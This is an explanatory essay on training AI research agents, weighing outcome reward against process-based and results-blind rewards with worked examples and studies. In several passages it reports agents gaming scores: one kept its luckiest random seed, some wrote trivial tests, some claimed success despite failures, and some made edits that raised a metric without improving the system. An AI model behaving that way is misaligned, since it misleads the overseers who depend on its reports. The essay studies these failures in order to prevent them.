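# Whether research agents can become capable without reward for whether their ideas work

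## How research agents are trained, and why results might be left out of the reward

A research agent is an AI system, usually a language model with access to tools, that proposes studies, runs them and reports what it finds. Developers train these agents partly through reward, which means scoring what an agent does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In mathematics and programming, the score normally depends on whether the answer or program is right. People disagree about whether the score in research should depend on whether the agent's idea worked.

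*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) gives a concrete example of this choice. It describes a population of about ten thousand agents, grouped into "labs", whose only starting instruction was to improve pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Several labs tried training a small model and growing it into a large one, instead of training the large one from scratch as usual. One lab rebuilt the whole pipeline to test this, counted the small model's training toward the large model's total compute, and ran each version three times. It reported 17% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), equivalent to reaching the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other labs tested the claim and did not all reach the same answer. Elsewhere in the population, a lab tried widening a model late in its training and found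 that this made the model unusable.

Suppose a developer trained agents on these two studies and rewarded them for their results. The agents that grew a model would be rewarded and the agents that widened one would get nothing, even if both experiments were equally well designed and the failure was worth knowing about. If the developer rewarded the quality of the work instead, both groups could score the same, and the agents would get no signal that one idea may save nearly a third of the compute while the other wrecked a model.

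### What research agents do in late 2026

*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of research agents, describes the full cycle of research as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, testing the hypotheses against evidence and revising beliefs based on the results. Agents now do much of the middle of that cycle. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish on their own at 46%, up from 23% in March. The figure was 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia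 artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, and some of them told the company that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell in advance which ideas deserve the effort. An outside test suggests the same. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The team's essay for AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the experts, then dropped them based on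 low-quality or synthetic data. Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and reward

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which published its full training recipe in *K2-Horizon* (2026), pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other text. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and accounts for most of the training cost.

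Reinforcement learning comes later, and the model now learns from its own attempts. It tries a task, something scores the attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the *reward*. The *policy* is the model's way of behaving, expressed as the probability of each possible next token or action given its current input. Training changes the policy to raise the average reward. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning separately for five kinds of work, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. In each, the model acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome.

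A raw score is hard to learn from, since a mark of 0.6 might be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Group-relative training deals with this by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with each other. If an attempt earns reward r, and the group's average is m, then the attempt's *advantage* is

A = (r − m) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (some versions leave out the division). Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

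If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed, and successes get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeded, its advantage would be about +2.6, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when a judge gives all eight the same mark.

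Two features of this method matter for research. In its simplest form, the update applies one advantage to the whole attempt, so a pointless step in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the step that led to the success. The method also requires a group of attempts to compare. Eight attempts at a mathematics problem take little compute, but eight attempts at the model-growing study would require eight sets of training runs.

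### Marking the answer or marking the working

A developer who uses *outcome reward* pays for the answer, idea or program turning out to work. A developer who uses a *process score* pays for how well the agent reasoned, designed the work and carried it out. A schoolroom problem shows how far apart the two can be. Three attempts at simplifying 16/64 go as follows:

- Attempt A strikes out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, and writes 1/4.
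- Attempt B divides top and bottom by 4 to get 4/16, then by 4 again to get 1/4.
- Attempt C divides by 4 to get 4/16, then slips and writes 1/8.

Striking out digits isn't valid, but here it happens to give the right answer. The table shows each attempt's score under both kinds of scoring and how it compares with the group's average. The process score is the fraction of steps that are valid.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Against the average | Process score | Against the average |
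|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.50 |
| B | 1 | +0.33 | 1 | +0.50 |
| C | 0 | −0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under outcome reward, training strengthens the bogus method as much as the sound one. This tends to correct itself over many problems, because striking out digits usually gives a wrong answer. Process scoring catches the fault at once, but it requires a judge (the person or model doing the marking) who can tell a valid step from an invalid one, whereas outcome reward requires only an answer key.

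Even when the correct answer is known, checking whether an agent's answer matches it can be tricky. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) is about agents that search the web to answer questions, which are commonly rewarded only when their answer matches the known one. In that paper, a fairly weak language model that judged whether the two answers agreed was a much better source of reward than a formula that counted overlapping words.

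A new study has no answer key. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) contrasts research agents with coding agents, which have tests to pass, and describes what developers use instead. They can check that the agent finished the task, but an agent can also finish a study with a broken comparison. They can require the files a completed study should produce, which shows that the agent did something but not that its conclusion follows. Software tests will pass a correctly programmed measurement even if it was taken on the wrong data. Developers can also have a language model read the write-up, but that is the part the agent can most easily control.

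The obvious remaining option is to base the reward on the result itself, meaning whether the grown model beat the one trained from scratch. That is at least a factual question, but the agent produces the evidence used to answer it. It picks the baseline, decides how many runs to do and chooses which ones to report.

### Why results might stay out of the reward

Human scientists have the same problem. Journals have long preferred positive findings, which gives ambitious researchers a reason to run many small studies and write up the most persuasive one. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* describes one remedy, a publishing format first proposed in 2012. Researchers submit their question and method before they collect any data. If reviewers approve these, the journal accepts the paper on condition that the researchers follow the plan. A second review checks that they did and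 that their conclusions fit the data, but a positive finding doesn't make acceptance more likely.

Registered Reports seem to change what gets published. A 2021 study by Anne Scheel, discussed in Works in Progress' *Notes on Progress*, found that in psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. The format can't account for the whole gap, since the scientists who choose it are probably more careful to begin with.

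The case for doing something similar with agents rests on how reinforcement learning works. A human author can resist the temptation to chase a positive result, but a policy update reinforces whatever the high-scoring attempts did. Suppose an idea has no effect, so repeated runs differ only by chance. If the results are normally distributed, the best of twenty runs will on average be nearly two standard deviations above the true value. If seven of eight attempts at this idea report their average and the eighth reports its best run, only the eighth looks like a success. It therefore gets the largest advantage in the group, and training teaches the model to report its best run instead of its average.

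Something close to this has happened, though not in training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents at Anthropic pursue a score on a hidden test. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest and built on it. The score only guided the agents' search. If the score had also been a training reward, the trick would have become more common.

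Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no significant gaming when they read their agents' logs and code. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. But they were writing for expert readers and had no single score to raise. Some collaborators on the study also objected that settling too early on a negative result is a little like gaming. An agent whose reward ignores results would be free to do this.

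Inflated claims may also have sources other than reward for results. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a complete machine-learning paper with off-the-shelf models. Three failed, and the models kept claiming success despite obvious failures. The project did not train the models to get good results, so they already had this habit, and changing the reward for research might not remove it.

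Some people who run large groups of agents have already adopted practices from journals. Asaria and colleagues allocate computing time based on proposals, so a lab doesn't lose funding when its idea fails. On the preprint platform alphaXiv, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies between August and November 2026, and their communities gave negative results the same standing as positive ones, according to the Russian site iXBT in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with recent preprints by people. They rated the agents' work higher for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and somewhat lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). AI judges may well favour AI prose, so the scores deserve some caution.

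These arrangements govern funding and recognition but do not change the models. A further proposal is to apply the journals' rule to training by using a *results-blind reward*, which does not depend on whether the study's result is favourable. The question is whether an agent trained on such a reward can still become a capable researcher.

One view is that research agents must be rewarded for whether their ideas work if they are to become capable. The hard part of research, on this view, is knowing which ideas are worth trying, and an agent can learn that only if training favours attempts whose ideas worked. An agent trained only in careful method would run experiments well but would not know which ideas to test.

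The other view is that research agents can become capable without reward for whether their ideas work. Before research training begins, models have already learned a great deal from pretraining and from outcome reward on mathematics and code. On this view, a competent judge can teach them the rest by grading how they reason, design experiments and interpret evidence.

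## What it means to withhold reward for results

Both views depend on what counts as reward for an idea working. A developer could ignore the results of an agent's studies when scoring it but still let the agent read those results as it works. The developer could also score the agent with a judge trained on thousands of earlier results. People could reasonably disagree about whether such an agent has gone without reward for results.

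### The strict form and the weaker form

Suppose an agent carries out a study with question and design x, gets result y and writes report z. Its reward is a function R(x, y, z). Outcome reward rises when y is favourable, meaning that the agent's idea appears to have worked. Results-blind reward does not rise because a result is favourable, and it has two forms.

In the strict form, the reward depends only on the question and design:

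R(x, y, z) = f(x)

The judge can mark the study before it runs, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the mark.

In the weaker form, the judge also looks at what happened, but only to check that the work was sound and the report faithful. To write this exactly, split the result into two parts, y = (c, e). Here c is the outcome of checks on the experiment itself, such as whether the baseline trained properly, and e is the finding that the study was meant to obtain. Then

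R(x, y, z) = g(x, c, m)

where m measures how faithfully z reports c and e. The judge has to read e to work out m, but a favourable e earns nothing extra. If two studies have the same design, pass the same checks and report equally faithfully, they earn the same reward, even if one found that the idea worked and the other found that it didn't.

The first review in a Registered Report, of the question and method, matches the strict form, and the second, of the finished study, matches the weaker one. PCI Registered Reports, a review service whose recommendations many journals accept, calls the checks in c "outcome-neutral". The term means that researchers specify the checks before seeing any results and that the checks don't depend on the main hypotheses. PCI Registered Reports gives the example of a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth, where researchers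 already knew the right answer.

PCI's reviewers ignore how important or novel a question is, but a results-blind reward can take both into account. A judge may give a higher score to an important question, or to an idea that looks likely to work, as long as it sets the score without using the result. Scores may then correlate with results, since the designs that a good judge scores highly should succeed more often. The definition excludes any score that changes when the result changes and the design stays the same.

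A developer can test whether results affect a system's choices by swapping the results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports such a test on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate research from hypothesis to paper. Each system scores its experiments to decide which to report. The researchers took five candidate studies that ranked in the same order on every measure, then reversed the order of their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. A scorer that ignored test results would have kept choosing the same candidates, but both systems favoured candidates with strong test scores, even when their other scores were weak.

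Those scorers select experiments and do not train a model, but the same swap would work on a judge used in training. For the weaker form, the developer would also have to rewrite the report to match the new result, because otherwise the judge would be right to mark the report down as unfaithful.

The definition also has to cover filtering. A developer who retrains an agent only on the attempts whose ideas worked has in effect given those attempts a reward of 1 and the others a reward of 0.

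### Four routes from results to the agent

The most direct way to reward results is to reward an agent for the results of its own studies. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a pure case, in which a language model proposes ways to improve the training of other models and an automated system tries each one. The reward is the idea's validation accuracy or, in the pretraining experiments, one divided by the validation loss. An idea that fails to run earns zero. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that this kind of training raised the average reward but did not improve the best ideas, because models converged on simple ones.

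An agent also reads results while it works. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers by directing a separate coding agent. In one task, a small neural network had to learn to produce a regular rhythm. After the first training run failed, the coding agent tried to build the network by hand instead of training it. Faraday stopped it and put together a training recipe that worked. An agent can respond to a bad result in this way whatever its reward depends on.

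This is possible even under the strict form, because most studies have several steps. The essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes a scheme in which an agent proposes a step, a judge sometimes marks the proposal before anyone carries it out, and the agent then takes the step and continues. (*MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), presents the training method of that name, which requires that approval of a step never use its observed consequences.) When the agent proposes its second step, it knows how the first turned out. That result is now part of x, so the judge can ask whether the new proposal is a sensible response to it.

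Results can also reach the agent through whatever trained its judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans without running any experiments. The reward was the fraction of rubric items that a plan satisfied, with a penalty for excessive length, so it met the strict definition. But a language model wrote those rubrics from finished papers. For example, one task was to design a system that improves language models' instructions for using software tools. The rubric required the plan to specify when the system should stop revising, to prevent overfitting, although the task description did not include this requirement. The researchers behind the source paper may well have learned this by trying. Goel and colleagues told the rubric-writing model to leave out specific outcome numbers, but the rubrics could still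 carry lessons from the results.

Some training data for judges depends less on results. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends public reviews of research proposals, which record how experts evaluated ideas before anyone had tested them. But those experts formed their opinions partly by watching earlier ideas succeed and fail.

The remaining way for results to influence the agent is through its earlier training. The scientific literature in its pretraining data reports many results, though relatively few failures, and earlier outcome training rewarded the agent for what worked in mathematics and code.

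A results-blind reward restricts only how R responds to y, the result of the agent's own study. Results can still influence the agent in other ways. The agent can observe them, because observations are an input to the policy, not to the reward. They can also shape the judge's training, which determines f or g before the new study has a result, and the agent's starting policy, through pretraining and earlier outcome training. An agent could therefore learn from millions of results and still have a results-blind reward.

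Reward from a judge can turn into outcome reward if the developer keeps updating the judge on the agent's latest results, because the judge would then give higher marks to ideas similar to ones that had worked. To avoid this, the developer has to freeze the judge or train it only on other people's studies.

### Whether the idea worked, the study was informative or the claim is true

People use "success" in research for at least three different things. Suppose an agent's idea is to train a model on easy documents before hard ones. The idea worked if this order really produces a better model. The study was informative if its data tell a reader something useful about whether it does. The claim is true if what the report asserts is correct. Any one of these can hold without the other two:

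- The order helps slightly, but the agent trains only one model each way, so chance could easily explain the difference. It reports that the method halves the cost of training. The idea worked, but the study shows very little and the claim is false.
- The order makes no difference, and twenty careful runs show this. The agent reports a benefit anyway. The study was informative to anyone who looks at the data, but the idea failed and the claim is false.
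- The order makes no difference, and the agent reports this after a single pair of noisy runs that could not have detected an effect. The claim is true by luck.

*Beneath the Diff* (2026) examines agents that repeatedly edit code and use a measured score to decide what to keep. These agents can settle on a narrow set of edits that reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved. Outcome reward is based on the measured gain, which is evidence that an idea worked but doesn't guarantee it.

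A judge can reward informativeness without looking at the result, but rewarding the information a study turned out to provide would bring back outcome reward. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of working and the experiment will settle whether it does. In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a success would carry about 3.3 bits and a failure about 0.15. If reward were proportional to those bits, a success would earn about 22 times as much as a failure.

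The judge could pay for the expected information instead, which is

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits

One way to withhold reward for results is to reward the agent for the information an experiment is expected to provide. This reward depends only on the experiment's design and the odds that the idea works, so a success and a failure receive the same reward. It is highest, at 1 bit, for ideas with an even chance of working, so it would encourage the agent to test ideas whose outcome is hard to predict. However, the judge has to know the odds, and estimating them is a large part of research judgement.

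Truth is harder to reward, because a new study has no known answer to check claims against. In the weaker form, the judge can reward only claims that the evidence supports, and some of those will be wrong.

### Hard cases

While debugging, an agent runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether each part of its code behaves as intended. A strict reward can't count these tests, because nobody knows whether they pass until the code runs. The weaker form can, because a passing test shows that the experiment works as designed without showing what the finding will be. But it can't count a test that passes only if the new method beats the old one, because that test measures the finding itself. It also matters who writes the tests. Farquhar and colleagues had an agent write tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning,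 the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy.

Tuning a learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, means trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error. Here the agent uses results, but as observations. The problem starts if the reward rises as the error falls, because the agent can then get more reward by tuning its own method more thoroughly than the baseline. A results-blind judge could check that both methods received the same number of tuning attempts and that the report gives this number. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journal reviewers ask similar questions, including how many configurations researchers tested and whether they added their robustness checks afterwards. The judge could also require the baseline to reach its published performance, since this is a check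 on the experiment.

A pilot study is a small trial before the main one. Its findings become part of x for the main study, and PCI Registered Reports lets researchers use them to form hypotheses and estimate effect sizes. But an encouraging pilot makes the main study look more plausible, so the judge will probably give the main study a higher mark. If training credits that mark to the whole attempt, the agent has a reason to run pilots that make its ideas look good. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes how to prevent this by letting each mark affect only what the agent did since its previous step. An agent that abandons an idea after a discouraging pilot should also be able to earn full marks.

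The essay also raises a problem that seems harder to fix. The judge doesn't know what the agent is unsure about, so it can only reward pilots that look useful to the judge, and these may not resolve the agent's uncertainty.

A computer can check a formal proof line by line. A complete proof is correct exactly when every step is valid, so checking the process also checks the outcome. The reward can be neutral about direction if it is the same for disproving a conjecture as for proving it. But if a sensible attempt that does neither gets no reward, the agent is still rewarded for the outcome of finding an answer. The strict form would require the judge to score the plan before the agent tried it.

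When Falck and colleagues trained an agent to replicate known findings, its reward depended partly on results, even though it contributed no idea of its own. The judge saw the original figure, which the agent did not, and the reward was the average of five marks. Two were for how closely the new figure matched the original and how well it supported the paper's claim. The other three were for whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its computing time and whether it behaved with integrity.

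The marks for matching the figure and supporting the claim depend on y and make up two-fifths of the reward. If the published finding were wrong, an agent that honestly failed to reproduce it could lose those marks. A results-blind version of the reward would have to drop both. Falck and colleagues suggest that judging whole attempts afterwards may leave less room for gaming than a fixed benchmark does. They may be right, but a judge's reward can still depend on results.

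Some tasks are judged by their results. If the job is to make a program faster, a careful attempt that leaves its speed unchanged has failed. Anthropic calls research problems like this "outcome-gradable", and its agents did well on one of them, training a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, compared with 23% for the best of four earlier methods that two researchers had spent seven days tuning. A developer who withholds reward for results on such a task can still use the results to choose among outputs, for example by keeping the fastest program and discarding the others. This choice counts as reward only if it is used to train the agent.

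### Scoring an ablation that found nothing

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out whether that part matters. Suppose an agent has added a step to a program that answers medical questions. The step re-ranks retrieved articles so that the program reads the most relevant ones first. The agent predicts that removing this step will lower accuracy by three percentage points. It trains and tests five versions with the step and five without, which average 71.4% and 71.2% accuracy. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference of 0.2 points has a standard error of about 0.95. A true effect of three points is therefore very unlikely, and whoever maintains the program can consider deleting the step.

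A developer could score this study in four ways:

- Outcome reward pays 1 if the report shows a drop of at least two points and 0 otherwise.
- Under the strict form, a judge marks the design against a ten-item rubric. It meets eight items, so the reward is 0.8.
- Under the weaker form, the judge averages the 0.8 for design with a mark for the experiment's checks (1.0) and one for the report's faithfulness (0.9). The reward is 0.9.
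- A results-trained judge has learned from past ablations that steps like this one usually matter. It gives the proposal 0.7 before the study runs.

The table shows these scores alongside two alternatives. In one, removing the step lowers the measured accuracy by three points. In the other, the agent finds no effect but reports a drop.

| Scoring method | No effect, reported honestly | Three-point drop, reported honestly | No effect, reported as a drop |
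|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict form | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weaker form | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Results-trained judge | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only the weaker form penalises a false report, and only if the judge notices it. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect faulty methods in automated research. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. The strict form gives the agent no reason to report honestly or even to run the study well, so a developer who used it would have to teach both some other way.

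Outcome reward also affects how the agent designs its experiments. If the step has no effect, chance alone will produce a measured drop of at least two points about 2% of the time with five runs on each side, and about 17% of the time with one. If the true effect is three points, the five-run design earns the reward 85% of the time and the single-run design 68%. Under these assumptions, the single-run design earns more reward on average whenever fewer than about 47% of the agent's ideas have a real effect, and it uses a fifth of the computing. The accuracy formula in *Continually self-improving AI* would discourage the agent from running any ablations, because removing part of a system seldom improves its accuracy.

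The results-trained judge is the hardest of the four to classify. It would give an equally careful ablation a lower mark, perhaps 0.3, if similar components had rarely mattered in the past. Over many studies, this would teach the agent to prefer the kinds of ideas that have tended to work. The judge meets the strict definition because the result of the new study never changes its score, but its scores carry some of the same information as outcome reward. Ought, a research organisation that favours supervising process, places a similar arrangement between process and outcome. An agent that became a capable researcher this way would not have been rewarded for whether its own ideas worked, but its training would still have depended on whether other people's did.

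## The argument that research skill needs feedback on which ideas succeed

The case for rewarding research agents when their ideas work rests on four premises:

1. Often nobody can tell whether an idea works before trying it.
2. A judge who has not seen the results therefore makes systematic errors.
3. An agent trained to satisfy that judge cannot reliably surpass it.
4. Nothing else supplies the information that the judge lacks.

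The argument needs the errors to be systematic. Suppose a judge gives an idea the score

s = q + b + n

where q is how good the idea really is, n is random error, and b is an error that recurs whenever an idea has a certain feature. Random error slows training down, but it averages out over many attempts. The recurring error doesn't. If the judge gives a little extra to every proposal that promises a large survey, those proposals get a higher advantage each time, and the agent learns to promise surveys.

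### Forty-three ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well expert opinions of an idea hold up once someone has carried it out. In an earlier study, the team had collected ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human experts and others from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea gave the agent's ideas higher scores.

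For the follow-up, the team recruited researchers through social media, conferences and direct contact. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished. One dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest left for personal reasons. Those who finished had published about 15 papers on average. Participants named the topics they preferred, such as coding or social bias, and the team gave each of them a random idea from those topics so that nobody could pick the most promising one. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 one of the model's, and the team didn't tell them which.

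Participants had three months to turn the idea into working code and a four-page paper. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiment, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. The team checked the changes. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after execution.

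| Measure | Human ideas, before | After | Change | Model's ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Before execution, the effectiveness score was a forecast. Afterwards, it reflected how the method actually compared with existing ones.

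The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas scored higher at first and lower at the end, but the study doesn't establish that they were worse. The final differences are significant on every measure except novelty if each review counts separately, but on none if each idea counts once. The second analysis is safer because reviews of the same project aren't independent. Poor execution probably doesn't explain the fall. Participants spent fewer hours on the model's ideas (94 against 113), but reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the original idea.

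The early scores were also bad at ranking individual ideas. The average forecast of effectiveness for human ideas was almost exactly right, but the correlation between an idea's forecast and its later score was only 0.02. The correlation for the model's ideas was 0.17. Early and late excitement scores for the model's ideas correlated at −0.32, so if anything, proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting.

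### Ideas are partly predictable

These correlations are only weak evidence that experts can hardly tell in advance which ideas will work. With only 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.25 and 0.54.

Disagreement among reviewers also makes ideas look less predictable than they are. The correlation that a study measures is roughly

measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

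where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the early and late scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between ideas. If both were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2.

The ideas were also very similar. All were prompting methods that one person could test within three months, and experts had written nearly half of them. Ranking reasonable ideas is harder than telling a reasonable idea from a hopeless one. An untrained agent may propose plenty of hopeless ideas, which a judge can score low without seeing results. As the agent improves and its proposals all become reasonable, the judge's scores will become less useful for predicting which ones will work.

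A more careful judge could have caught many of the problems in the proposals, before anyone ran an experiment. One of the model's ideas needed data that did not exist. Six others relied on people to evaluate the outputs, and the participants replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas doesn't change the main result. Reviewers of the finished papers also complained about missing baselines and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

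Careful reading of a proposal could not have settled whether its method would beat a simpler one. A reviewer of the finished paper on the model's idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" gave it a low score because the method did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, a result the proposal could not have contained.

The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Judges can rule out many bad ideas in advance, but they are poor at predicting which of the rest will work.

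### Which errors a judge could correct without results

The fall in the model's scores is good evidence of systematic error. Reviewers overestimated the effectiveness of the model's ideas by almost two points on average, but did not do the same for human ideas. They must have been responding to something more common in the model's proposals.

Ambitious evaluation plans may be part of the explanation. One of the model's proposals called for native speakers of several languages to rate a system's answers, and a reviewer thought this analysis could be a major contribution. The participant had a language model rate them instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper listed the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. An agent trained on the first reviewer's scores could learn to propose evaluations that nobody would carry out.

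Many reviewers also scored proposals on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote that an idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". A developer could reduce this error by asking the judge to rate separately the idea's chance of working and its value if it does. A checklist covering cost and baselines would help with other errors. Neither remedy requires the judge to see results.

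Another possible remedy is to tell the judge where an idea came from. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating research from evaluating the process that produced it. The reviewers in the experiment could evaluate only the research. If they had known which ideas came from a model that tends to oversell, they could have taken two points off each of those ideas' scores.

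Taking two points off every score would make the scores more accurate, but it would not help to train the model. Group-relative training compares an agent's attempts with each other, and the differences between their scores would stay the same. The harmful errors are those that favour some of an agent's ideas over others for bad reasons. The correlations within the model's 24 ideas are the relevant evidence, but they are too imprecise to separate such errors from noise.

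A judge trained on results might avoid some of these errors. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on papers whose results are known. Such a judge could learn, for example, that elaborate prompting methods tend to perform worse than expected.

The second premise is therefore too strong. Judges who haven't seen the results make consistent mistakes, but a developer can correct some with better instructions and others with evidence from past studies. How much error would remain is unknown.

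### Whether a judge's errors put a ceiling on the agent

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that such errors limit what an agent can achieve. They use the term "human prejudgement" for reward from an expert who judges an action, such as a scientist agent's suggested experiment, without seeing its consequences. They argue that such reward usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate.

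In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton recommend "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. An agent searching for stronger materials could be rewarded based on tensile strength in a simulation. Human opinions can also be grounded if they are based on the results of the agent's actions. Someone who has eaten a cake can give a grounded reward for the recipe, but an expert who has only read the recipe can't.

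Silver and Sutton have since started companies based on learning from experience. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's start-up is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes its goal as agents that continuously learn from their own experience.

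The essay supports the ceiling with examples, not with an experiment that compares the two kinds of reward. Several are board games, where the program learns for certain whether it won. A historical example is closer to research. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments, observing the results and changing their principles. This history is a good reason to let an agent learn from results, but it doesn't show that the agent's reward has to rise when its idea succeeds.

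Rewarding an agent with a judge's scores limits how skilled the agent can become only where the judge's estimates are wrong. Suppose a judge could score each idea at its true chance of working. An idea with a 30% chance would get 0.3 every time. Under outcome reward, it would get 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, which also averages 0.3. Both rewards would therefore train the agent towards the same ideas, but the judge's would be less noisy and would not reward luck. Filan (2025) makes a similar point in an interview with David Lindner, a co-author of MONA, the training method based on approval of single steps. Filan says that if the approval signal equalled the true expected reward, the method would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

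An agent may also surpass its judge at producing ideas, because recognising a good idea can be easier than having one. Lindner says he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it's a great idea he would not have come up with himself. He expects feedback from someone like him could train an agent to do research much better than he does.

Even a weak judge can help in this way. Suppose that the quality of an agent's ideas follows a normal distribution and that the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with quality. If the agent proposes ten ideas and the judge picks the one with the highest score, the chosen idea will on average be

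0.2 × 1.54 ≈ 0.31

standard deviations better than the agent's usual idea, where 1.54 is the expected value of the highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. A perfect judge would gain the full 1.54. Training the agent to produce more ideas like the chosen ones would raise its average, and repeating the process could take it past the judge's own ideas. The gains would stop once the judge could no longer tell the agent's better ideas from its worse ones.

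But Lindner also admires a proposal before seeing its results, which weakens his example. When Si and colleagues tested experts on this kind of judgement, the experts did badly. It is probably easier to recognise a sound experimental design than to produce one, but these results give little reason to think it is easy to recognise an idea that will work.

An agent might also keep some good judgement that its judge lacks. If two ideas receive the same score, training favours neither, so the agent can keep preferring the one it considers better based on its earlier training. Lindner argues similarly that if an agent writing its own software tests earned the same reward for trivial and thorough tests, nothing would push it away from its initial habit of writing reasonable ones. Filan replies that trivial tests are the easiest to write. A research agent whose judge scores ideas equally might likewise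 drift towards whichever ideas are easiest to propose.

### Move 37

The best-known example of an AI system finding something experts would have missed comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played the professional Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, was one that human players would not have made. Farquhar and colleagues expect that their own method would have prevented AlphaGo from learning the move, and they use it to illustrate this limit.

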